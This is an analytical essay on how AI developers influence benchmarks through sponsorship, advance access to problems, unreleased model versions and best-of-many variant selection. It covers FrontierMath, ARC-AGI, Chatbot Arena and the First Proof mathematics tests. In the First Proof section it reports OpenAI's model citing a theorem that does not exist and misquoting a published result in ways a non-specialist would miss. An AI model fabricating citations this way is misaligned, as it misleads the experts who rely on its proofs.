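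There is no evidence that OpenAI has asked for anything in return. Its gift goes to students, and it may simply want good relations with people it hopes to hire. Huawei's tie to the olympiad is looser. The IMO Foundation, which helps pay the olympiad's running costs, advertises an "IMC Challenge by Huawei" in its news feed.

The olympiad also attracts money from companies that do not enter AI systems. HSBC was the principal partner of the Shanghai event (HSBC, 2026), and the trading firm XTX Markets was the principal sponsor in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Like a bank, an AI developer may want goodwill from its sponsorship, but it can also gain from an official gold medal and from rules that let it announce one quickly. The IMO already does not let the host's coordinators settle the marks of the host's own students, and it could adopt a similar rule for decisions that affect a sponsor's AI entry.

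In July 2025 the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) learned that some AI companies had received invitations to compete on site. The IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record that the idea had come up in sponsorship discussions and had gone ahead independently of the committee. One member cited the IMO as a warning, describing an "immense backlash" there over AI companies' participation and, above all, the lack of transparency.

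## Who owns the test, who sees it first and which model takes it

An AI developer can gain influence over a test that other people write and mark by sponsoring a contest. It can also pay for the problems, see them in advance, or enter a version of its model that the public does not get. Disputes over all of these practices broke out between December 2024 and April 2025, involving FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and Chatbot Arena, three benchmarks built by outsiders.

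A benchmark score becomes a capability demonstration when a developer builds an announcement around it. OpenAI did this on 20 December 2024, when it announced its o3 model with record scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI.

### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch left them unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25%.

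The public learned on the day of that announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. The terms became public about a month later, after a contractor complained online that Epoch had not told contributors about OpenAI's involvement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the test in a way that its competitors could not.

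Before announcing the benchmark in November, Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the funding, but it got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. Its contract allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them and did not name the company. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems by email. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with them.

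Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Several readers asked for a written agreement, which would have given OpenAI more to lose by breaking it, although outsiders could not have checked compliance with either kind. Even without training on the problems, a company that has them and their answers can tune a model to the test by running every draft of the model on them and keeping the drafts that score best.

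An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development in any way. The score is some evidence for the denial, since a model that had memorised the solutions should have got far more than a quarter of the problems right. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI didn't use the problems to choose between versions of the model, because that would have raised the score by less.

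The usual protection against both uses is a held-out set, test problems the developer does not get. Epoch's statements about its own set were confusing. Besiroglu first wrote as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until Epoch had used the set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch then explained OpenAI would also own the set's 50 problems and receive the questions but not the solutions.

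The economist Paul Romer found this inadequate. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted Epoch to test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, because a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so cheating this way would be deliberate and fairly expensive. Withholding the solutions protects well against casual use, such as automatically scoring each new draft of a model. Epoch also could not have kept the questions secret for long, since testing a model on OpenAI's servers means sending the questions to OpenAI.

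### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In Epoch's own test, the released model solved about 10% of the problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's result to 18 April, four months after OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch, quoted by BusinessGhana, suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing power or tested it on different problems. FrontierMath had 180 problems in November 2024, and Epoch tested the released model on 290. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the December model on its own benchmark. It said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

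If the 290 problems included the original 180, the change of problem set cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored nearly 16% on the full 290. The model, the computing power or the harness must also have made a difference. There is no good evidence that OpenAI's December figure was false, but it came from a system that customers could not use.

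Epoch's test is also evidence on whether OpenAI's funding gave it influence over Epoch. The institute published a score less than half the one OpenAI had announced, and reporters covered the difference widely. The secrecy clause had delayed disclosure of the funding, but the contract allowed Epoch to publish its own measurements.

### FrontierMath's errors and a test without an answer key

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also publishes its test settings. For each problem, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before submitting one answer.

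Because the problems were secret, few people could check them. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch posts that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The two o3 scores disputed in 2025 therefore came from a faulty test and were probably both too low.

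The faults could help settle whether answers leaked. Where the answer key was wrong, a model that solved the problem would give a different answer, while a model that had learned the key would repeat its mistake. Only OpenAI can check o3's December 2024 answers for such matches, because it ran that test in-house.

In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a test with no answer key. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that it consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI lists 17 of the problems as since solved, by humans or AI. A sponsor could still try to influence which problems go into such a test, but it could not get the solutions in advance.

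The same month, Epoch ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics on an index that combines many benchmarks, but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### What o3 scored on ARC-AGI, and at what price

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes some puzzles for training and practice. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set and reserves a fully private set for its own competition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that OpenAI's model o3 could not take the fully private test because the competition runs entries on its own servers and o3 ran only on OpenAI's servers.

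For the December 2024 launch, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set. This was legitimate because the set exists for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without that data, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

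ARC Prize allowed entries on its public leaderboard to spend up to $10,000, and it gave first place to the smaller of the two runs, which scored 75.7%. But the model was a preview without a price, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost from other models' prices, and its estimates kept changing. *ARC-AGI-2 (2025)*, which introduced the next version of the benchmark, gives $200 per puzzle for the smaller run and $20,000 per puzzle for the larger one. ARC Prize's page now gives $26 and $4,560. At $200 per puzzle, the smaller run's 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000 in total, twice the limit, and the run would not have qualified. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Token counts are a steadier measure than cost. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger used 5.7 billion.

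The foundation tested o3 again after its release. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) and the earlier report, and all are for the same semi-private set of 100 puzzles.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
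| Released model, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released model, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No official score |

OpenAI confirmed that the model it was selling differed from the preview and had less computing power available. It had tuned the released model for products and had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI. Because all of this changed at once, the drop in score does not show how much training on ARC puzzles had helped the preview.

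At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that result because the model tended to finish easier puzzles first. If the unanswered puzzles count as wrong, the score is about 30%. A developer running its own test could have announced 82% and put the number of puzzles answered in a footnote.

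### ARC Prize's present rules

In November 2025 ARC Prize announced donations from five AI companies whose models it might test. It also announced a panel of academics, including Mitchell, to review its methods. Under the foundation's current policy, donors get no access to hidden puzzles and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, must stay out of decisions about that company's models.

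Testing a commercial model on the semi-private puzzles exposes them to the model's maker, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes as a leakage risk. ARC Prize therefore requires each company to agree not to retain the data, and it replaces the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles, because a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private ones have leaked. Outsiders cannot see whether a company keeps the agreement, as with OpenAI's promise to Epoch, but ARC Prize can remove the results of a company that breaks the rules and ban it from future tests.

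The policy also limits the cost of a run to $10,000 and counts only one run, so a company cannot submit its best of several. These rules do not settle which harness to use. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, underrated its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted the model to keep its earlier reasoning and long conversations to be condensed, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

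ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's complaint was reasonable, since its harness gave better results for less money. But news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made this comparison too. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

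### Meta's special version of Llama 4

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale in chess.

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch text, which Willison reproduces, reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) found that its answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

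Meta had not broken an explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its title, points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. LMArena nevertheless said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please human voters. It added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. Meta stated the rating accurately, but did so in an advertisement for a different model from the one that had received it.

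### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested many models on the site in secret. They collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and identified who had made the anonymous models by using the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the site's separate image leaderboard, and ten to Google. LMArena did not publish the scores of variants that a company chose not to release.

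The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than others. The attribution to Meta rests largely on text the models generated about themselves, and the abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* refers only to "one provider". LMArena's published list of errors it saw in the paper did not include the number 27.

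Choosing the best of many variants inflates a rating even if all of them are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating μ plus a random error, because only a sample of users has voted. Let σ be the standard error, the typical size of that random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected rating of the best of n variants is

μ + σ · ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, Φ(z) is the chance that an error is below z standard errors, and the integral runs over all values of z. The result is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. So the best of 27 equally good variants should appear about two standard errors better than it is. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is 46%. Pass@k rises with the number of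 attempts for the same reason, but in that case the successful attempt really is correct.

How many rating points this is worth depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. After v votes, the win rate has a standard error of 50/√v percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of roughly 347/√v rating points.

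| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected gain, best of 27 | Expected gain, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues checked the effect on the real site by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the two scores' margins of error overlapped. Arena was right, since with margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise, and here it would have gained four places.

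### LMArena's reply

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, reporting in one passage a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and in another about 50 points from twenty. LMArena calculated 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the rough figure of 14 above. It also objected, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily and that this spread determined the size of the gain.

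LMArena was right about the simulation. For the best of twenty variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than random error produces after a few thousand votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. The researchers did find such differences when they entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

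LMArena saw nothing wrong with a gain of this kind. It argued that benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best model, and that the rating is deserved if the company releases the winner and users prefer it. But the winning variant is the one that best suits the site's voters, and as Meta's emoticons suggest, it may not be the most accurate.

LMArena also stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and keep quiet about the rest. LMArena answered the charge of favouritism better. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any company could enter several if LMArena had capacity, and it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. But Singh and colleagues had found no private variants from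 academic laboratories.

Companies on the leaderboard also see much of the test. A developer that serves its own model receives every question visitors put to it, and the researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, they found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that seeing similar questions helps on that kind of test, but it does not measure how much any company gained on the Arena.

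The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to about three private variants at a time. LMArena did neither, but it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any model that a company has tested anonymously now gets a preliminary score until it has enough new votes. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. They also pay Arena for private evaluations, according to Sacra's investment research note *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

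### Which safeguard addresses which problem

These disputes produced a number of remedies, and each addresses a different kind of influence.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who paid and who has access | Contributors and readers mistaking a sponsored test for an independent one | The sponsor using its access |
| Withholding solutions | Training on the answers; scoring every draft automatically | Paying experts to solve the problems |
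| Using new or unsolved problems | Advance knowledge of the answers | Entering a special version |
| Testing the released model | Customers mistaking a prototype's score for the product's | A misleading score until the release |
| Fixing the harness and budget | Settings that only one entrant gets | Settings that happen to suit one model |
| Collecting new votes after the choice of variant | Gains from lucky errors | Tuning a model to voters' tastes |
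| Publishing every variant's score | Hiding weak results | Private testing somewhere else |

New votes reduce the advantage a variant gained by luck, because they are independent of the votes that led the company to pick it. If 27 equally good variants each collect 1,000 votes, the winner's expected advantage is 22 points. If the winner alone then collects another 2,000 votes, the first 1,000 make up a third of its total, and the advantage falls to about 7 points. If the site counted only the new votes, the expected advantage would be zero.

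Retesting the released model did the most to correct the public's understanding of o3, and neither Epoch nor ARC Prize needed OpenAI's internal records to do it. But nobody can retest a model before its developer releases it, so for four months the only scores anyone could quote were those from the preview.

A developer can also abandon a model that does badly. Arena publishes scores only for models that companies release. ARC Prize promises to publish an unreleased model's result within 30 days of its release, but sets no deadline if the model never comes out. A company could therefore have either organisation test several unreleased models, then release the one that did best without having to reveal how the others scored.

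## Tests run by an outside referee

Epoch AI and ARC Prize published scores that developers would not have chosen, but both depended on the developers for access to new models, and Epoch also depended on OpenAI for funding. An outside referee can control more of the conditions than they did. In 2026 a group of research mathematicians started First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. By the second of its three rounds, the organisers were choosing the problems, running the systems and arranging the marking.

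### The trial round in February 2026

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions from their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less and had kept the proofs off the internet and out of talks. They posted encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions before releasing the key on 13 February.

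First Proof uses fresh questions for each round, and anyone can inspect them once the round is over. This avoids a problem Epoch had with FrontierMath, where secrecy kept outsiders from finding its errors. But each question can be used only once, and the organisers estimated that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable ones a year.

The organisers took no funding for this round, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company. But they controlled little apart from the questions. Participants ran their own systems, and the organisers requested complete transcripts but did not require them. The organisers also set no formal marking scheme, and they said their list of questions was not yet a benchmark. Some participants submitted the results of week-long exchanges between people and models, and nobody could say how much of the mathematics came from the models.

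OpenAI disclosed that staff working on its entry had passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts to submit, which is like scoring pass@k with an expert picking the answer. OpenAI called the work a fast sprint, admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like", and said it hoped to discuss a more rigorous test with the organisers.

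### How the second batch worked

The organisers announced the second batch in March 2026 and published the results on 10 June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage.

The organizers began by asking mathematicians in many fields for problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, the mathematician Anna Gilbert recalls about 20 questions at the early stage. Contributors agreed not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September, and not to discuss their problems with an AI system that kept the data. One outside expert checked each human proof.

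Before the test, each contributor also wrote a statement about how new the argument was and how hard the problem would be. Richard Schwartz, who set a problem about Möbius bands, wrote that a good graduate student could solve it fairly quickly by adapting his published proof of a related conjecture, but might need years without it. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. All three systems that solved the problem followed his paper. Because Schwartz wrote his statement in advance, readers know he was not playing down the achievement after seeing it.

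In late April the contributors tried the candidate problems on public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a limit of 30 minutes and through a service that retained no data. (In the first round's pre-tests, the organisers understood the companies' terms to let Google keep the questions for three days and OpenAI for 30.) The models solved none of the ten problems the organisers eventually used. The organisers dropped two other candidates because the models had found results in the literature that more or less settled them.

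This filter makes the final set harder for the models used in the pre-tests than an unfiltered set would be. One of the four entrants relied on one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the contributors had not tried because it was not available without data retention. The filter removed only two problems, so it can explain little of the difference in the entrants' scores.

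To enter, a team had to supply a program that called only models available to the public on 28 May. The program received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further human input. It had to log how many tokens it used, but the organisers set no limit. They rented the machines themselves, started a fresh one for each program, copied the team's code onto it and collected the output.

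The organisers controlled the prompts and the harness, but the models still ran on their makers' servers, so the organisers could not inspect them. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", which seems fair. A company could in principle have given its own entry special treatment, but two university teams used the same OpenAI model in the same test and did about as well with it.

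Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days. They saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three referees marked each solution. They used the grades of a mathematics journal: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with an error got minor rather than major revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking it again.

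### What the four systems scored

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 | 5.8 hours for nine problems |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) | 7.8 hours |

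Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil solved a problem about a random differential equation using a different method from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger result. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem posed by Larry Guth.

Two of OpenAI's answers show why specialists were needed to mark them. The answer to Guth's problem quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and deduced the result in a few lines. It credited the theorem to an earlier paper of Guth's, but that paper contains no such theorem. In the problem about the random equation, OpenAI's model misquoted a published result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, which hid the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-specialist would have trouble finding that error.

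The organisers told the referees to rate any correct, comprehensible proof at minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations, so a pass did not mean that a journal would have accepted the solution. ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius problem followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, down to the labels on his diagrams, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected the solution at once if a person had submitted it. The score of six therefore measures correctness, as most readers would assume, but mathematicians expect more than that from a colleague.

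The three systems had similar scores, and the largest difference between them was cost, which a table of scores alone would have hidden. ProofCouncil spent 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed one more problem. UCLA's harness spent 41 times as much and passed the same number.

### The failed runs

ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6, a problem about lattices, because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. The organisers left the entry blank. They thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved the problem flawlessly, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had done so and ProofCouncil matched or beat it on every other problem.

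However, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, according to a footnote to the cost table. If the organisers had let both systems try again, the scores might have been 7 and 5. If they had allowed neither a retry, the scores would have been 6 and 4. The organisers could easily resend one prompt, whereas ProofCouncil was a complete program that had to handle its own errors within 24 hours. Even so, the company's entry got a second chance that the university's did not. The organisers could have settled which retries to allow by announcing a rule before the test.

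Momus's team also reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model. Its single pass accurately records what the program did that day, but it is a poor estimate of what its design or Gemini 3.1 Pro could do. An outside referee doesn't ensure that a system runs properly, and a developer testing in-house would have fixed the fault and started again.

### How independent the referees were

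*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls First Proof an independent assessment. First Proof is not fully independent, but the organisers published the referees' reports, so outsiders can examine where it falls short.

The people who wrote the problems suggested the referees. In a narrow field there may be few other ways to find someone qualified, but a contributor's colleagues might favour the contributor's own approach. The marks show little sign of this, since referees passed solutions to three problems that took a different route from the human proof. One contributor, Schwartz, seems to have marked answers to his own problem. A solution to the Möbius problem passed even though a referee complained that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the papers cited, and the missing paper was Schwartz's.

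The referees knew that every solution came from an AI system, but not which system. This kind of blinding prevents favouritism towards a company, but mathematicians might still be biased for or against machines in general. The organisers could have tested for this by mixing in a few human proofs.

The four editors, who turned the referees' recommendations into final verdicts, did know which system was which. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list every recommendation in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, which shows how much discretion the editors had. For 38 of the 39 solutions, the referees all agreed on whether the solution should pass. The exception was UCLA's answer to a topology problem, which the editors passed although one of the three referees wanted major revisions. The editors could therefore have changed the headline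 scores by at most one point without overruling a unanimous panel. However, the referees' opinions were not fully independent, because they met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions.

The editors had more freedom in choosing between passing grades. On the same topology problem, OpenAI's and Princeton's solutions each received one recommendation of flawless and two of minor revisions, but the editors rated OpenAI's "essentially flawless" and Princeton's as needing minor revisions. They had grounds for this, since a referee had praised the writing in OpenAI's solution and Princeton's used notation that most mathematicians would consider wrong. But the editors knew who had written each solution, so a count of only the flawless solutions depends partly on judgements that weren't blind.

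### Donations from the companies under test

First Proof asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had donated, and a grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was pending. Part of the money went to the referees as modest research funding. The project has a conflict of interest because it gains from the goodwill of the companies whose systems it judges.

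The organisers responded to this concern in the report. The donations pay for creating problems and assessing solutions, and none goes to the editors or directors. The foundation publishes its expenses, and it raised other money from foundations to test university teams. These measures remove the most direct form of influence, but the project still depends on the companies for part of its budget, and a company that disliked its results could stop donating.

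The results so far show no sign of favouritism. OpenAI's entry finished behind a university team's in June and was accused in the report of inventing a theorem. Donors, like contest sponsors, could more easily gain from decisions about the rules, such as who may enter, whether to cap spending and when to allow a retry. That makes the second attempt at Problem 6 awkward, though nothing connects it with OpenAI's donation.

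### The same problems with an entrant as the marker

In September 2026, a group that included much of UCLA's June team tested a new harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems without the organisers. Jiang and colleagues report ten passes out of ten, compared with a best official score of six.

Several conditions had changed. Ansatz used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved eight problems in a first pass with a time limit. The researchers then lifted the limit for the other two. For one, they first made the system consult a model about a new approach, and the system then solved the problem. On the other, about weighted sums of random variables, it reached a partial result after a further run of up to 27 hours, and the researchers counted this as a pass. Another language model compared the results with the published answers. Jiang and colleagues describe these comparisons as "not proof reviews".

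Not all of this was lenient. In June the human referees had also passed ProofCouncil's partial answer to the problem about random variables, because the contributors' own solution was partial too. Ansatz had no web access, so it could not look up the published proofs. Jiang and colleagues disclose every change and warn that their figures differ from expert validation. The result could still be reported as "ten out of ten on First Proof", but the figure closest to the June conditions is the eight from the first pass, before any human referee had read a proof.

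The researchers also tested a version of the harness in which the AI agents judged the intermediate results they had written. The agents rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI verifier then reread 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, and one of the seven problems that this version had apparently solved no longer counted. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, so the 10% rejection rate is not an estimate of the overall error rate, but the separate verifier was clearly stricter even though it was also a language model.

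### The third batch in October 2026

The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October. Thirty referees marked the solutions at Carnegie Mellon University, and First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October.

| System | Main model | Correct solutions | Problems left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 |
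| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |

Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Humanize was the first entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its run cost about $2,000, and all its solutions contained major errors. Citations had improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

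The redesigned test allowed human proofs to run to 12 pages instead of eight. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so poor citations no longer affected the mark for the mathematics. Jiang and colleagues explain that the organisers also introduced negative marks, using a scale from −1 to 1, and counted a solution as correct if it averaged at least 0.5 for correctness.

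Negative marks change what a system should do when it is unsure. In June a wrong proof cost no more than a blank page, and OpenAI's prompt told its model not to return until it had a complete proof. Suppose that a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. If a system's chance of being right is p, submitting is worth

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. A system that can judge its own proofs should therefore leave a problem blank when it thinks it is more likely wrong than right.

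Siege was the only system that did this. It submitted five solutions, three of them correct, while MerLean submitted ten, four of them correct. MerLean ranks higher by number of correct solutions, but Siege ranks higher under the simplified marks above, with 3 − 2 = 1 point to MerLean's 4 − 6 = −2. Someone who has to check every proof by hand may well prefer Siege. These totals are only an illustration, because the organisers' actual marks were finer.

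First Proof controls how a system runs, but the entrant decides which system to send. Anthropic chose Opus 5.5 for its entry, Siege. A more powerful Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, was already public and appears in ProofCouncil's list of models. A score of 3 is therefore weak evidence of the best that Anthropic's public models could do.

### Why the batches cannot be pooled

Results from the three batches are not comparable enough to measure progress. The first batch has no official marks. The second and third used different problems, proof lengths and scoring rules, and the incentives for leaving a problem blank also differed. The organisers balanced each set across fields and perceived difficulty, but they could not ensure that two sets of research problems were equally hard.

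Even if the two sets were equally hard, ten problems in each would be too few to measure a change of this size. OpenAI's entries solved five problems in June and seven in October. If those 12 successes had been distributed at random among the 20 problems, October's set would have included seven or more of them about a third of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine. These two scores cannot show how much better GPT-6 Astra is at mathematics than GPT-5.5 Pro, though there are plenty of other reasons to think it is much better.

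First Proof's own announcement contains a small error of this kind. It says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch, but ProofCouncil gained three, since its official score in June was six. Two would be correct if Problem 6, the failed run, had counted as a success.

Comparisons within a batch are safer because all the systems face the same problems and referees. They are still limited, because three of the October systems, including the top two, had web search switched on, and each system ran only once. First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027, with a separate test of open-weight systems to find out how they fail.

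### Contests designed for AI systems

Terence Tao used the example of an olympiad team whose leader changes the format to explain his concern about AI results. He wrote in 2025 that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with the students unless the tests follow a controlled method that the competing teams did not choose themselves. This is a strong argument for giving AI systems their own contests. Those contests can limit the number of processors or forbid a contestant from working as a hundred parallel copies, which a student contest has no reason to do. They also need not draw attention away from the students at their closing ceremony.

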